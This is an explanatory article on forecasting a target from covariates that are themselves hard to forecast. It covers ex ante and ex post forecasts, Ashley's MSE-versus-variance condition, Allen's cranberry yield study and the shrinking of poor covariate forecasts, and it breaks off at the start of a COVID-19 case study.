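# Forecasting with covariates that are harder to forecast than the target

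## Targets, covariates and three kinds of forecast

Forecasters often predict one quantity from others. An electricity company may forecast demand from temperature, and a finance ministry may forecast household spending from incomes. Statisticians can often estimate such a relationship fairly well from past records. Using it to forecast is harder, because forecasters usually have to predict the future temperature or incomes first.

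Wheat offers a simple case. Suppose a forecaster fits this equation to past harvests (the numbers are invented):

$$\text{yield} = 14 - 0.4 \times \text{average summer temperature}$$

Forecasting next year's yield from temperature requires next summer's temperature, which is not yet known. The forecaster can use a temperature forecast instead, but each degree Celsius of error in it moves the yield forecast by 0.4 tonnes per hectare. The forecaster can also leave temperature out and extrapolate from past yields, which avoids this error but loses any information temperature would have added.

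### The basic terms

The *target*, y, is the quantity the forecaster wants to predict, which here is the wheat yield. A *covariate*, x, is another variable that helps to predict the target, which here is the summer temperature. Statisticians also call covariates predictors, regressors, explanatory variables or exogenous variables. The *horizon*, h, is the time between the forecast and the outcome it predicts, so a December forecast of the following August's harvest has a horizon of eight months.

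Forecasters commonly score forecasts by their *mean squared error* (MSE), the average of the squared errors. Errors of 1, −2 and 2 tonnes give an MSE of (1 + 4 + 4)/3 = 3. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than several small ones with the same total.

A *random walk with drift* is a series that changes each period by a constant average step plus an unpredictable shock:

$$y_{t+1} = y_t + d + e_{t+1}$$

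Here d is the average step and e is the shock. For example, if a town of 50,000 people grows by an average of 1,000 a year, the natural forecast for five years ahead is 55,000, the last value plus five average steps. Each shock changes the level permanently, so the uncertainty accumulates. If the shocks are independent with variance σ² and the forecaster knows d, the MSE at horizon h is hσ². A typical error of 400 people at one year ahead therefore becomes 800 at four years.

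### Univariate, ex ante and ex post forecasts

A *univariate forecast* uses only the target's own past and the calendar. An *ex ante forecast* uses only what the forecaster knew when making it, so any unknown covariate values must themselves be forecast. Univariate forecasts also fit this definition, but we use "ex ante" only for forecasts with covariates. These are usually *plug-in forecasts*, in which the forecaster estimates the equation on actual values of the covariate and then puts in the covariate's forecast.

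An *ex post forecast* uses the covariate's actual values for the forecast period but withholds the target's. Nobody could have made it in time, because the covariate's values were not yet known. Haitovsky, Treyz and Su (1974), in *Sample Period Simulations and Mechanical Ex Post Forecasts*, ran such tests on econometric models of the economy. They called the setup unrealistic but used it because it isolates the error that comes from the model alone. The test is fair only if the forecaster estimates the equation without data from the forecast period.

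In the wheat example, suppose the forecast temperature for next summer is 18 degrees, the actual temperature is 20, and the harvest is 5.9 tonnes. Extending past yields would have given a forecast of 6.5 tonnes.

| Forecast | Temperature used | Forecast yield | Error (actual minus forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | none | 6.5 | −0.6 |
| Ex ante | 18 (forecast) | 6.8 | −0.9 |
| Ex post | 20 (actual) | 6.0 | −0.1 |

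The equation did well here and the temperature forecast did badly. For any linear equation in which the covariate has coefficient b, the ex ante error splits exactly into those two parts, with hats marking forecasts:

$$y - \hat{y}_{\text{ante}} = (y - \hat{y}_{\text{post}}) + b\,(x - \hat{x})$$

In the example, −0.9 = −0.1 + (−0.4 × 2). Nearly all of the miss came from the thermometer.

One harvest is too little evidence, so the forecaster repeats the comparison over many years and looks at the MSEs. If the ex post forecasts beat the univariate ones and the ex ante forecasts lose to them, the equation is sound and the temperature forecasts are the problem, so better seasonal forecasts would help. If even the ex post forecasts lose, better temperature forecasts are unlikely to help, because the equation has the wrong form, the relationship has shifted, or there were too few harvests to estimate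 it from. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos recommend comparing ex ante with ex post forecasts for this diagnosis in *Forecasting with regression*, a section from a draft of their textbook's second edition. Those two forecasts are enough to show where the errors come from, but the forecaster still needs the univariate forecast to decide whether to use the covariate at all.

There is a catch. Squaring and averaging the identity above leaves a cross term:

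$$\text{MSE}_{\text{ante}} = \text{MSE}_{\text{post}} + b^2\,\text{MSE}_x + 2b \times \text{average of } (y - \hat{y}_{\text{post}})(x - \hat{x})$$

If the equation's errors are unrelated to the covariate's forecast errors, the last term is about zero and ex ante forecasts must do worse than ex post ones. But the two kinds of error can offset each other. For example, an equation that exaggerates the damage from heat will look better than it should if the temperature forecasts are too low in hot years. An ex ante forecast that beats the ex post forecast from the same equation is therefore a reason to suspect the equation.

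The benchmark also needs care. *Time Series Regression VII*, a worked example in MathWorks' MATLAB documentation, forecasts a default rate from four covariates measured a year earlier. It sensibly recommends comparing the model with a baseline that holds the last observed default rate constant, and it reports a root mean squared error (the square root of the MSE) of 0.12 for the model and 0.29 for the baseline. However, the code for the second figure subtracts the last observed rate from the model's forecasts instead of from the actual default rates. The 0.29 is therefore not the baseline's error, and the comparison does not show whether the model was more accurate. The comparison also uses only three held-out observations.

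### When a covariate's value becomes known

How much of this matters in practice depends on when the forecaster learns the covariate's value.

Some covariates, such as dates and public holidays, are known in advance. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, for example, forecast Australia's quarterly beer production from a time trend and the season. Ex ante and ex post forecasts are the same when all the covariates are known in advance. A firm's own plans for prices, promotions and its advertising budget can also be known in advance. These plans may affect the target before they take effect, since customers who expect a promotion next week may put off buying today.

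*Causal models and predictors*, a chapter of a textbook on demand forecasting, contains a case that shows how much a known covariate can be worth. The data are one product's monthly sales and advertising spending from January 2005 to August 2021. The test covers the last twelve months, one month at a time, with the equation re-estimated at each step. The first of those equations was

$$\text{sales} = 4{,}241 + 48.77 \times \text{advertising}$$

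The regression's forecasts had a mean absolute error of 1,954, compared with 4,810 for exponential smoothing, a univariate method that gives recent observations the most weight. Adding an effect for each month of the year raised the regression's error to 2,590, and averaging the regression with exponential smoothing gave an error of 2,861.

The regression used each month's actual advertising, so strictly this is an ex post test. It is also an ex ante test only if the firm had settled its budget a month ahead, which the chapter takes to be common practice. If the firm had not, the regression's advantage would probably shrink to very little. Sales had a correlation of 0.87 with the same month's advertising and 0.00 with the previous month's. Since sales follow the same month's advertising so closely, last month's advertising would also correlate with this month's sales if it predicted this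 month's advertising well, so it can hardly do so. A forecaster with only past advertising to go on could do little better than use the average, and the sales forecast would be nearly flat.

Other covariates are useful after a delay. Housing starts run ahead of roofing work, and a busy clinical telephone desk runs ahead of a busy emergency room by a few hours. Here the forecaster can use a *lagged covariate*, a past value already on record:

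$$y_{t+h} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_t + \varepsilon_{t+h}$$

The error ε is the only term on the right-hand side that has to be forecast, and the forecaster sets it to zero. However, each horizon needs its own equation, and the link between the covariate and the target may weaken as h grows. In the advertising data, the link has already disappeared at one month. Late publication has a similar effect, because a statistic published three months after the period it describes is at least three months old when the forecaster uses it.

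The forecaster must forecast the remaining covariates, such as the weather or household income. The forecast can come from a simple extrapolation, a separate time-series model, or an outside body such as a government agency. A separate model can require a lot of data. MathWorks describes a vector autoregression, in which each covariate depends on past values of all the covariates. With four covariates and three lags, the forecaster must estimate 52 coefficients, in addition to those in the model of the target.

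Weather is a further complication because much of it is seasonal. Ice cream sales and temperature both rise in summer, so they would be correlated even if temperature had no effect on sales. A univariate forecast with a seasonal pattern already captures the usual summer rise. Temperature can improve that forecast only through departures from the seasonal norm, which are the part of the weather that is hard to forecast. *Causal models and predictors* therefore insists on testing such a model with the weather forecasts available at the time, since a test with actual weather would overstate its accuracy. The chapter also advises starting the search for covariates with those known in advance.

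A variable can change groups as the forecast horizon changes. An advertising budget set one month ahead is known for a one-month forecast but not for a six-month one. Temperature can be forecast much more accurately for tomorrow than for next summer.

### What "conditional" means

A *conditional forecast* assumes a stated future path for the covariate, as in "if next summer averages 20 degrees, the yield will be 6.0 tonnes." An *unconditional forecast* is a forecast of what will happen, without assuming such a path. It may still use covariates. MathWorks lists two ways of making one: model the target's own history, or forecast the covariates and put those forecasts into the equation. An ex ante forecast with covariates is therefore unconditional, even though the arithmetic looks the same as for a conditional one. An ex post forecast is conditional on the path the covariate actually took.

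The arithmetic can be identical down to the last digit. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos fit an equation for quarterly growth in US consumption:

$$\hat{y} = 0.55 + 0.28x$$

where x is the percentage growth in personal income. If income grows at its historical average of 0.72%, consumption grows by 0.75%, with a 95% interval from −0.45% to 1.94%. As an answer to the question "what if income grows at its average rate?", that is a conditional forecast and the interval fits it. But average growth is also a perfectly ordinary forecast of income. Someone who uses it that way gets the same 0.75% as an unconditional forecast, and now the interval is too narrow, because it makes no allowance for income turning out differently. Every percentage point by which the income forecast misses shifts the consumption forecast by another 0.28 points.

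In *9.3 Forecasting*, a later section of the textbook, a forecaster with unknown covariates can either model them separately or assume values for them. The example there assumes average income growth for the next eight quarters. The result is a prediction if the forecaster believes that assumption and otherwise the answer to a what-if question, so the two are easy to confuse.

The definitions above follow MathWorks. Some econometrics textbooks instead call a forecast unconditional only if every covariate value it uses is already known, which makes the plug-in forecast conditional.

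### Three views of the problem

A model can use both covariates and the target's own history. In *Forecasting data and methods*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos describe a model that forecasts hourly electricity demand from the latest demand, the current temperature, the time of day and the day of the week. They also give reasons to leave covariates out: the system may be poorly understood, the forecaster may only care what will happen and not why, the covariates may be too hard to forecast, or a model that uses only the target's history may be more accurate.

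The textbook section *Forecasting with regression* states that forecasting the covariates can in many cases be "more challenging than forecasting directly the forecast variable without using predictors". The remark is made in parentheses, with no data to support it. It doesn't settle what to do in such cases, since a covariate that is harder to forecast than the target may still carry some information that the target's past lacks.

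Some forecasters leave out a covariate when its forecast is too poor, and the economist Richard Ashley derived a condition for when to do so. Others keep the covariate but give its forecast only as much weight as its accuracy justifies. A third group considers equations with covariates most useful for conditional forecasts, which help a planner compare outcomes under different prices, policies or summer weather.

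## The case for leaving out a covariate that is badly forecast

The temperature equation in the wheat example was nearly right, but its forecast was less accurate than an extrapolation of past yields because the temperature forecast was two degrees out. The decision to drop temperature for good should depend on the average size of its forecast errors, not on one bad summer. In *On the usefulness of macroeconomic forecasts as inputs to forecasting models*, Ashley (1983) found that including a covariate makes forecasts of the target worse whenever the MSE of the covariate's forecasts exceeds the covariate's variance.

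### Where the condition comes from

Measure x and y from their means, so that zero stands for an average value, and suppose that

$$y = \beta x + \varepsilon$$

The forecaster knows β, and the error ε is unrelated both to x and to the forecast of x, written x̂. The plug-in forecast of y is βx̂. Its MSE splits up as in the earlier formula for ex ante forecasts, and the cross term vanishes because ε is unrelated to x and x̂:

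$$\text{MSE}_{\text{with}} = \beta^2\,\text{MSE}_x + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

A forecaster who drops x has only the mean of y to go on, and so forecasts zero. The error is then βx + ε, which gives

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{without}} = \beta^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{with}} - \text{MSE}_{\text{without}} = \beta^2\,\big(\text{MSE}_x - \text{Var}(x)\big)$$

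Including x makes the target's forecast less accurate when the bracket is positive. Leaving x out has the same effect as forecasting that x will equal its average, and the MSE of that forecast is the variance of x. Ashley's condition therefore tests whether the covariate's forecasts are more accurate than its average.

Here is the wheat example again, with invented temperatures for five summers, in degrees above or below the average:

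| Summer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual temperature | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Forecast temperature | −4 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 4 |
| Squared error | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The variance of temperature is 2 and the MSE of its forecasts is 3.2. With β = −0.4 and Var(ε) = 0.1, the yield forecasts have an MSE of 0.16 × 3.2 + 0.1 = 0.61 if the forecaster uses the temperature forecasts, and 0.16 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.42 if the forecaster ignores them. A weather service whose forecasts had an MSE of 1 would lower the yield MSE to 0.26.

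The size of β affects how much including the covariate changes forecast accuracy, but not whether it helps or hurts. A stronger relationship therefore makes a bad covariate forecast more harmful. If each degree lowered the target by 0.8 tonnes instead of 0.4, using the forecasts in the table would do four times as much harm. A close fit to past data is therefore not a reason to keep the covariate.

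We can write the comparison as a ratio, r = MSE of x's forecasts / Var(x). Knowing x exactly would lower the MSE of the target's forecasts by β²Var(x). Using a forecast of x instead achieves a fraction 1 − r of that reduction, which is a fifth when r = 0.8. When r = 1.6, as in the table, the fraction is negative, so including the forecast of x makes the target's MSE higher than leaving x out.

The temperature forecasts in the table contain some information, since they picked out the hottest and the coldest summer and their correlation with the actual temperatures is 0.76. They fail Ashley's test because they are too extreme. If the errors of a forecast are uncorrelated with the forecast itself, its MSE equals Var(x) − Var(x̂), which cannot exceed Var(x). The forecaster could therefore in principle improve any forecast that fails the test by making it less extreme, and those who prefer to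 shrink the coefficient start from this fact. But that requires a good estimate of how far to go, which the forecaster doesn't need if the covariate is left out.

The derivation overstates the benefit of including the covariate because it assumes that without x the forecaster knows only the mean of y. For most targets, past values also help predict future ones. If hot summers come in runs, for example, a poor harvest last year makes a poor harvest this year more likely. A univariate forecast captures some of this information, so leaving out temperature raises the mean squared error by less than β²Var(x), and including it can make the forecast worse even when r is below 1.

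### Tests on economic forecasts

Ashley compared the MSE of macroeconomic forecasts from various sources with the variance of the variables being forecast. For forecasts more than a quarter or two ahead, the MSE was commonly larger than the variance, with a few notable exceptions. In one example, the forecasts a business could buy were so inaccurate that a univariate model of the target looked preferable to a model that used them.

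Ashley drew two alternative conclusions and allowed that both might be true. One is that medium-range forecasts of many macroeconomic variables, such as the growth of gross national product, are no better than the historical average, which makes those variables useless as covariates. The other is that forecasters needlessly lose accuracy by substituting a covariate's forecast directly for its actual value, a practice Ashley called "a luxury that we cannot afford". Under either conclusion, this direct substitution is a mistake at these horizons.

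Ashley returned to the subject in 1988 with *On the Relative Worth of Recent Macroeconomic Forecasts*. *Forecasting in social settings*, a review of the field by Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020), cites that paper for the argument that forecasts of many macroeconomic variables are too inaccurate to use as explanatory variables.

Downsizing Government's *Accuracy of Macroeconomic Forecasts*, a page on a website that campaigns for a smaller US government, quotes similar evidence from the economist Edward Lazear for 1999 to 2013. The Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of the next year's economic growth missed by an average of 1.7 percentage points, and the administration's by 1.8. A constant forecast of 3.1%, the average of the preceding thirty years, would have missed by 1.5, even though growth averaged only 2.1%. However, the comparison covers fifteen annual forecasts for one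 country, the differences are small, and the figures are average misses rather than the squared errors that Ashley's condition uses.

With records this short, a forecaster who estimates r at 0.95 or 1.05 cannot be sure whether the true ratio is above or below 1. Lin, Chou and Chou's *Testing for the usefulness of forecasts* (2011) therefore developed formal tests of this ratio, by then known as Ashley's index. One test uses the ratio of MSE to variance, and another uses the difference between them. A third, Bayesian approach can include other information, such as a change in how the national accounts define a variable. The paper demonstrated the methods on forecasts of six variables from the US Survey of Professional Forecasters.

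Breitung and Knüppel (2018), in *How far can we forecast?*, tested the same comparison, but to find the horizon beyond which forecasts are uninformative. They used the average forecast from Consensus Economics' surveys of economic forecasters, and such averages tend to be very accurate. The forecasts of key macroeconomic variables were barely informative beyond two to four quarters. That is somewhat further than Ashley's quarter or two, but still short for a company that uses a forecast of economic growth to plan its capacity several years ahead.

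The limit also depends on how the forecaster expresses the covariate. Breitung and Knüppel cite earlier work by Galbraith and Tkacz that found forecasts of quarter-on-quarter GDP growth had little value beyond one quarter, while forecasts of year-on-year growth kept some value for about four quarters. This is partly because growth over the four quarters to next September includes quarters that may already be over at the time of the forecast. The forecaster should therefore run the test on the covariate in the form used in the equation.

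When a covariate has a trend, even an uninformative forecast of its level can have an MSE far below the covariate's variance. The average of GDP since 1950, for example, is a very poor forecast of next year's GDP, so almost any other forecast of its level will pass the test easily. For such series, Breitung and Knüppel apply their tests to the changes from one period to the next.

Breitung and Knüppel also show how much data is needed to tell whether forecasts are informative. In one set of simulations, the forecasts were slightly informative, with an MSE averaging 4% below the variance. Given 50 forecasts, the standard test for comparing two forecasting methods detected this in 12% of the samples, while a test based on regressing the outcomes on the forecasts detected it in 61%. As a rule of thumb, they suggest that the number of forecasts multiplied by 1 − r should be at least 10, which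 means at least 50 forecasts if r is 0.8 and 1,000 if r is 0.99.

### Cranberries in Massachusetts

*A Note on Forecasting with Econometric Models* (1984), by the agricultural economist P. Geoffrey Allen, applied Ashley's condition to cranberry forecasting. Ocean Spray, the cranberry growers' cooperative, had to decide how many storage bins to lease and wanted a forecast of the Massachusetts yield that it could update during the crop year. The crop year ended in November, so a forecast made in December could not use any of the coming season's weather.

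The equation explained the yield, in barrels per acre, from 1932 to 1979. It contained a time trend and dummy variables (which equal 1 when something applies and 0 otherwise) for sprinkler irrigation, used from 1962, and harvesting in flooded bogs, used from 1969 to 1971 and again from 1978. Biologists' statements had suggested seven weather variables, of which three remained after a search for a good fit: the average temperatures at Plymouth, Massachusetts, in the previous December, in February and in July. Each extra degree in February was associated with 0.92 more barrels per acre, and each extra degree in July with 1.24 fewer. The December coefficient, 0.34, was hardly larger than its standard error of 0.31.

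Allen forecast the temperatures with a time-series model and screened them with Ashley's condition. These are the results for forecasts one month ahead:

| Month | MSE of temperature forecast | Variance of temperature | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| December | 13.87 | 14.81 | 0.94 |
| February | 15.71 | 17.19 | 0.91 |
| July | 3.20 | 2.98 | 1.07 |

Allen dropped July because it failed the test. December and February passed, so Allen tried their temperatures in the yield equation, using first the actual values and then the forecasts. The coefficients in each case came from an equation fitted to actual temperatures.

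| Model of cranberry yield | MSE |
|---|---|
| Univariate model (ARIMA) | 97.08 |
| Time trend and technology dummies only | 57.32 |
| … plus actual December temperature | 57.27 |
| … plus forecast December temperature | 57.32 |
| … plus actual February temperature | 49.87 |
| … plus forecast February temperature | 60.52 |
| … plus actual December and February temperatures | 48.94 |
| … plus forecast December and February temperatures | 62.07 |
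| … plus actual December and forecast February temperatures | 64.65 |
| … plus actual December, February and July temperatures | 45.07 |

Using February's actual temperature cut the MSE from 57.32 to 49.87, but using its forecast raised the MSE to 60.52, so the forecaster would have done better to leave February out. The result would have been even worse in practice, because the table assumes a forecast one month ahead. In December the latest complete data were for November, so February was three months ahead. The forecast of December's temperature did no harm only because its coefficient was so small.

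A forecaster who leaves out a badly forecast covariate can still add it once its value is known. Allen advised using the trend and the dummies alone in December, adding December's temperature once it was recorded, and adding February's when that became available. By the end of February the MSE would be 48.94, about 15% lower than at the start.

The best model for December also did far better than the univariate ARIMA model, a common benchmark that extrapolates a series from its own past values and errors. The best model, which used a trend and dummies, had an MSE of 57.32, against 97.08 for the benchmark. The dummies are covariates too, but Allen treated them as perfectly predictable. So the study supports dropping covariates that the forecaster cannot forecast, but not dropping covariates in general.

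Allen also wanted forecasters to check the equation before blaming the covariates. Hudson and Capps had recently forecast the price of blue crabs from Chesapeake Bay, and their econometric model did worse than a univariate one even when it used the actual values of its covariates. Allen took this as evidence that the equation had the wrong form, since a model with more information should do no worse.

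All the errors in the cranberry table are in-sample, calculated on the 48 harvests to which Allen fitted the equations. Adding an actual temperature to an equation can never raise its in-sample MSE, so the rows with actual temperatures look somewhat better than they should. The rows with forecast temperatures don't have this advantage. Allen reports that forecasts for 1980 to 1983 confirmed the results, but that adds only four harvests.

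With February's temperature forecast in both cases, replacing the December forecast with the actual December temperature raised the MSE from 62.07 to 64.65. Better information about December should not make the yield forecasts worse, so a difference of 2.58 can evidently arise by chance in these data. The February forecast raised the MSE by 3.20, which is not much more. The study therefore gives good evidence that forecasting February's temperature brought no benefit, and weaker evidence that it did harm. Either finding would have been enough reason for Ocean Spray to leave it out.

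Allen also warned that the example might not be typical, because long-range weather forecasts are notoriously difficult.

### Why passing the screen guarantees nothing

February's temperature passed Ashley's screen and still made the forecasts worse. This is consistent with Ashley's result that failing the screen is sufficient for harm. As Allen points out, a covariate that passes can do harm too.

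In February, knowing the temperature lowered the MSE by 57.32 − 49.87 = 7.45. Under the formula, with r = 0.914, using the forecast temperature should have achieved 8.6% of that reduction, or 0.64, for an MSE of 56.68. The actual MSE was 60.52, so at least one of the formula's assumptions did not hold.

One possible cause is that temperature overlaps with the other terms in the equation. If Februaries happened to be warmer or colder in the years of sprinkler irrigation, the trend and the dummies would already account for part of the temperature effect. Dropping temperature would then add less than β²Var(x) to the target forecast's MSE, while errors in the temperature forecast would still add β² times their full MSE. Another possible cause is a chance correlation between the temperature forecasts and the equation's errors, which can easily arise in 48 harvests. Allen's figures do not show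 how much each contributed.

The derivation also assumes that the forecaster knows β, but in practice they have to estimate it. If the covariate's forecasts vary as much as the covariate does, estimating β from n observations adds roughly Var(ε)/n to the MSE. In the wheat example, with ten past harvests, that is 0.1/10 = 0.01. If r is 0.9 and the true effect is −0.4 tonnes per degree, the gain from the temperature forecast is 0.1 × 0.16 × 2 = 0.032, which is more than the added error. If the true effect is −0.1 instead, the gain is only 0.002, so including temperature increases the MSE even though temperature passes the screen. Makridakis and colleagues accordingly ask that the relationship be strong and precisely estimated.

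r is also uncertain. By Breitung and Knüppel's rule of thumb, it takes at least 116 forecasts to establish that a forecast with a true ratio of 0.914 beats the average, but Allen had about fifty Februaries.

A stricter threshold leaves some margin for the other sources of error. According to Allen, Ashley's testing indicated that there is always room to doubt the benefit of a covariate when r is above about 0.7. At that level, the forecast provides 30% of the benefit that the actual value would. December and February, at 0.94 and 0.91, were well above 0.7, so the stricter rule would have excluded all three months before Allen used any forecast temperatures in a yield equation. But 0.7 is a rule of thumb, and the right threshold will vary with the strength of the relationship and the length of the record. When r is below the threshold, the forecaster still has to compare the models on data,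 preferably on outcomes not used in the estimation.

The screen is attractive largely because it needs only a record of past forecasts of the covariate and its actual values. The forecaster does not have to know how the forecasts were made, and Allen saw no reason to exempt complex or judgmental ones, such as the US Department of Agriculture's planting-time estimate of the corn crop. Taylor and Tomek, who had studied corn prices in western New York, had complained that a standard error allowing for errors in the covariates was difficult to compute and typically gave an interval too wide to be useful. Allen replied that the MSE was more useful and not difficult to compute.

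One of Allen's reviewers suggested estimating the coefficients on the forecast temperatures from the start. Allen had never seen this in the literature and expected it to lead to the same result, because bad forecasts would tend to get statistically insignificant coefficients and the forecaster would then drop them.

### Two conditions for using a covariate

Ashley's condition accounts for errors in the covariate's forecast but assumes that the relationship between covariate and target is fixed. Makridakis and colleagues consider explanatory variables useful only if accurate forecasts of them are available and their relationship with the target is likely to continue into the forecast period. Otherwise, they consider time-series methods better.

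The same algebra shows why the second condition matters. Suppose the forecaster estimated the coefficient as b, it has since changed to β, and the covariate's forecast is perfect. The forecast of y misses by (β − b)x + ε, so that

$$\text{MSE}_{\text{with}} = (\beta - b)^2\,\text{Var}(x) + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

Without x, the MSE is still β²Var(x) + Var(ε). Including x raises the MSE if (β − b)² is larger than β², which happens when the coefficient has fallen to less than half its estimated value or has changed sign. In the wheat example, suppose farmers install irrigation and the effect of a degree shrinks from −0.4 to −0.1 tonnes. A forecaster who knows next summer's temperature exactly but uses the old equation has an MSE of 0.09 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.28, while one who ignores temperature has an MSE of 0.01 × 2 + 0.1 = 0.12.

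Makridakis and colleagues judge that electricity demand satisfies both conditions. It responds strongly to temperature, and meteorological services forecast temperature well a few days ahead. They judge that tourism demand satisfies neither, based on a forecasting competition in which purely time-series methods beat models with explanatory variables.

As a strict rule, this requires more than the algebra does. When r is 0.5, the covariate forecast's typical error is about 70% of the covariate's standard deviation, which few people would call accurate. Yet if the coefficient is stable and the other assumptions hold, the forecast still provides half the gain that the actual values would, and leaving the covariate out would lose that gain.

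## The case for keeping the covariate and weighting it correctly

Ashley's condition only compares using the covariate's forecast at full strength in the equation with leaving the covariate out. A covariate forecast that makes the target forecast worse at full strength may still improve it at half strength, so failing the test is not enough reason to drop the covariate.

### Why extra information cannot worsen an optimal forecast

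Suppose two forecasters have the same records of past wheat harvests, and the second also has a temperature forecast. The second forecaster can always ignore the temperature forecast, so their best possible harvest forecast is at least as accurate as the first forecaster's, however poor the temperature forecast is.

To put this in symbols, write I for the past harvests and J for the past harvests plus the temperature forecast. The conditional expectation E[y|I] is the average yield over all the cases in which the forecaster would have the same information I. Hendry (2008), in *The Econometrics of Macroeconomic Forecasting*, states the standard result that no other forecast from the same information has a smaller MSE. The MSEs of the two best forecasts are related by

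$$E\big(y - E[y|I]\big)^2 = E\big(y - E[y|J]\big)^2 + E\big(E[y|J] - E[y|I]\big)^2$$

There is no cross term, because the error of the better-informed forecast is uncorrelated with everything in J. If it were correlated with something in J, the forecaster could use that correlation to improve the forecast. The last term is the average squared change that the temperature forecast makes to the yield forecast, so it cannot be negative, and it equals the gain in accuracy.

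This does not contradict Ashley's result, because the plug-in forecast βx̂ is usually not the conditional expectation. If the equation's error is unrelated to x̂, then

$$E[y|\hat{x}] = \beta\,E[x|\hat{x}]$$

The equation should use the average temperature of the summers for which the weather service forecast x̂. When the service exaggerates departures from normal, that average is closer to normal than x̂.

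The argument assumes that the forecaster knows the conditional expectation, which in practice means knowing every coefficient. Hendry distinguishes predictability, a property of a series relative to some information, from forecasting, which is a procedure. For example, a series may depend on a past value in such an awkward non-linear way that no one manages to model it. The argument also assumes that the world is stable enough for past averages to still hold. If the relationship shifts, using more information can make a forecast worse.

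Squared-error loss matters less. Under absolute error, the best forecast is the median instead of the mean, but the colleague can still ignore the temperature forecast.

### Shrinking the covariate's forecast

Ashley (1985), in *On the Optimal Use of Suboptimal Forecasts of Explanatory Variables*, took up the question of how to use poor covariate forecasts. One answer follows from the same assumptions as the 1983 condition. Multiply x̂ by a weight w before putting it into the equation, again measuring everything from its mean. The MSE of the target's forecast is then

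$$\beta^2\big[\text{Var}(x) - 2w\,\text{Cov}(x,\hat{x}) + w^2\,\text{Var}(\hat{x})\big] + \text{Var}(\varepsilon)$$

A weight of 0 leaves the covariate out and a weight of 1 gives the plug-in forecast. The MSE is lowest at

$$w^* = \frac{\text{Cov}(x,\hat{x})}{\text{Var}(\hat{x})}$$

At this weight, the forecast x̂ achieves a nonnegative fraction, ρ², of the gain that the actual covariate x would bring, where ρ is the correlation between x and x̂.

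Suppose the covariate's forecast equals its actual value plus independent noise, and the noise has 1.5 times the covariate's variance. The forecast then has 2.5 times the covariate's variance, and the best weight is 1/2.5 = 0.4. The next table shows the part of the target's MSE that comes from the covariate (everything except Var(ε)), divided by its value when the forecaster leaves the covariate out.

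| Weight on the covariate's forecast | Covariate's share of the MSE |
|---|---|
| 0 (left out) | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 0.70 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 1.00 |
| 1 (plug-in) | 1.50 |

Compared with leaving the covariate out, the plug-in forecast raises the covariate's share of the error by 50%, while multiplying the same forecast by 0.4 cuts that share by 40%. The weight does not have to be exact, since any value between 0 and 0.8 reduces the error.

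Any weight between 0 and twice the best weight, w*, beats leaving the covariate out. Using the covariate at full strength, with a weight of 1, is therefore worse than leaving it out when w* is below one half. If the covariate's forecasts are right on average, this is exactly when it fails Ashley's 1983 test. The best weight is zero only if the forecasts are uncorrelated with the outcomes.

The five invented summers of the previous section show how much weighting can help. The best weight for them is 0.41, which lowers the MSE of the temperature forecasts from 3.2 to 0.85. The yield forecasts then have an MSE of 0.24, compared with 0.61 for the plug-in forecasts and 0.42 without temperature. These results overstate the benefit, because the weight was fitted to the same five summers.

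A forecaster can estimate w* by regressing the covariate's actual values on its past forecasts. If the intercept is zero and the slope is one, the forecasts need no correction and the plug-in forecast is right. *Rational Expectations and Macroeconomic Forecasts* (1983) reports such tests on quarterly forecasts from surveys that the National Bureau of Economic Research and the American Statistical Association had conducted since 1968. The inflation forecasts did very poorly, but the forecasts of several other variables generally did much better. Forecasters in those years tended to underestimate inflation, which calls for adding a constant to the forecast rather than shrinking it.

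### Regressing the target on past forecasts

A forecaster can also skip the separate weight and regress the target directly on past forecasts of the covariate. The slope of that regression is

$$\frac{\text{Cov}(y,\hat{x})}{\text{Var}(\hat{x})} = \beta w^*$$

so the coefficient already includes the right amount of shrinkage. This was what the reviewer of the cranberry paper proposed. If the equation contains other terms, such as a trend, the regression also allows for their overlap with the temperature forecasts, which was one possible reason why February's temperature passed the screen and then did harm.

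The regression can keep a covariate that the screen rejects, even when the forecasts are unbiased. Allen thought the two would agree in that case, but the noisy forecast in the table above is unbiased and fails the screen with r = 1.5. If the actual covariate explains half the variance of the target, the forecast explains 0.5 × 0.4 = 20% of it. In 48 observations, that gives a t-statistic of about 3.4, so the regression would keep the covariate.

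This approach requires an archive of genuine past forecasts, made at the horizon the forecaster now needs. A model's forecasts for years in its estimation sample are usually too accurate and would make the coefficient too large. If the weather service has improved its methods since the archived forecasts were made, the coefficient will be too small. The coefficient also no longer measures the effect of a degree of temperature on the yield, so using it to estimate the effect of a hotter summer would give wrong answers.

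### Lagged covariates and a separate equation for each horizon

With lagged covariates there is no need for an archive of forecasts, and the regression again does the shrinking.

Suppose the covariate's departure from its average each month is 80% of the previous month's, plus a random shock. The best forecast of the departure h months ahead is then 0.8ʰ times the current one. A regression of the target on the covariate h months earlier has a slope of β × 0.8ʰ, which is 0.80β at one month, 0.51β at three and 0.26β at six. The regression estimates this smaller slope directly from the data, so there is no need to forecast the covariate.

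Forecasters call this *direct* forecasting. In *iterated* forecasting, they instead predict the covariate one step at a time and put the result into the equation for the target. If the model of the covariate is right, the iterated method makes better use of the data, because the direct method estimates new coefficients for every horizon. If the model is wrong, its errors can compound from step to step, which the direct method avoids.

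A lagged covariate also has to contain something that the target's own past does not. Hendry points out that a variable's own lags may already capture the causes that acted on it. Last month's value may also be a rough first estimate. *Forecasting with measurement errors in dynamic models* (2004), a Bank of England paper, describes the resulting trade-off, in which the latest observations give valuable clues about shocks that will affect the target but are probably the least well measured. These observations are in effect noisy forecasts, and the case for shrinking them is the same.

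### A test on COVID-19 cases

In *Can auxiliary indicators improve COVID-19 forecasting and hotspot prediction?*, McDonald, Bien and colleagues (2021) tested lagged covariates by forecasting the number of new reported cases per 100,000 people, averaged over seven days, in each of 306 US hospital referral regions. They forecast 7 to 21 days ahead, using a separate equation for each horizon, and made forecasts for every day from 9 June to 31 December 2020.

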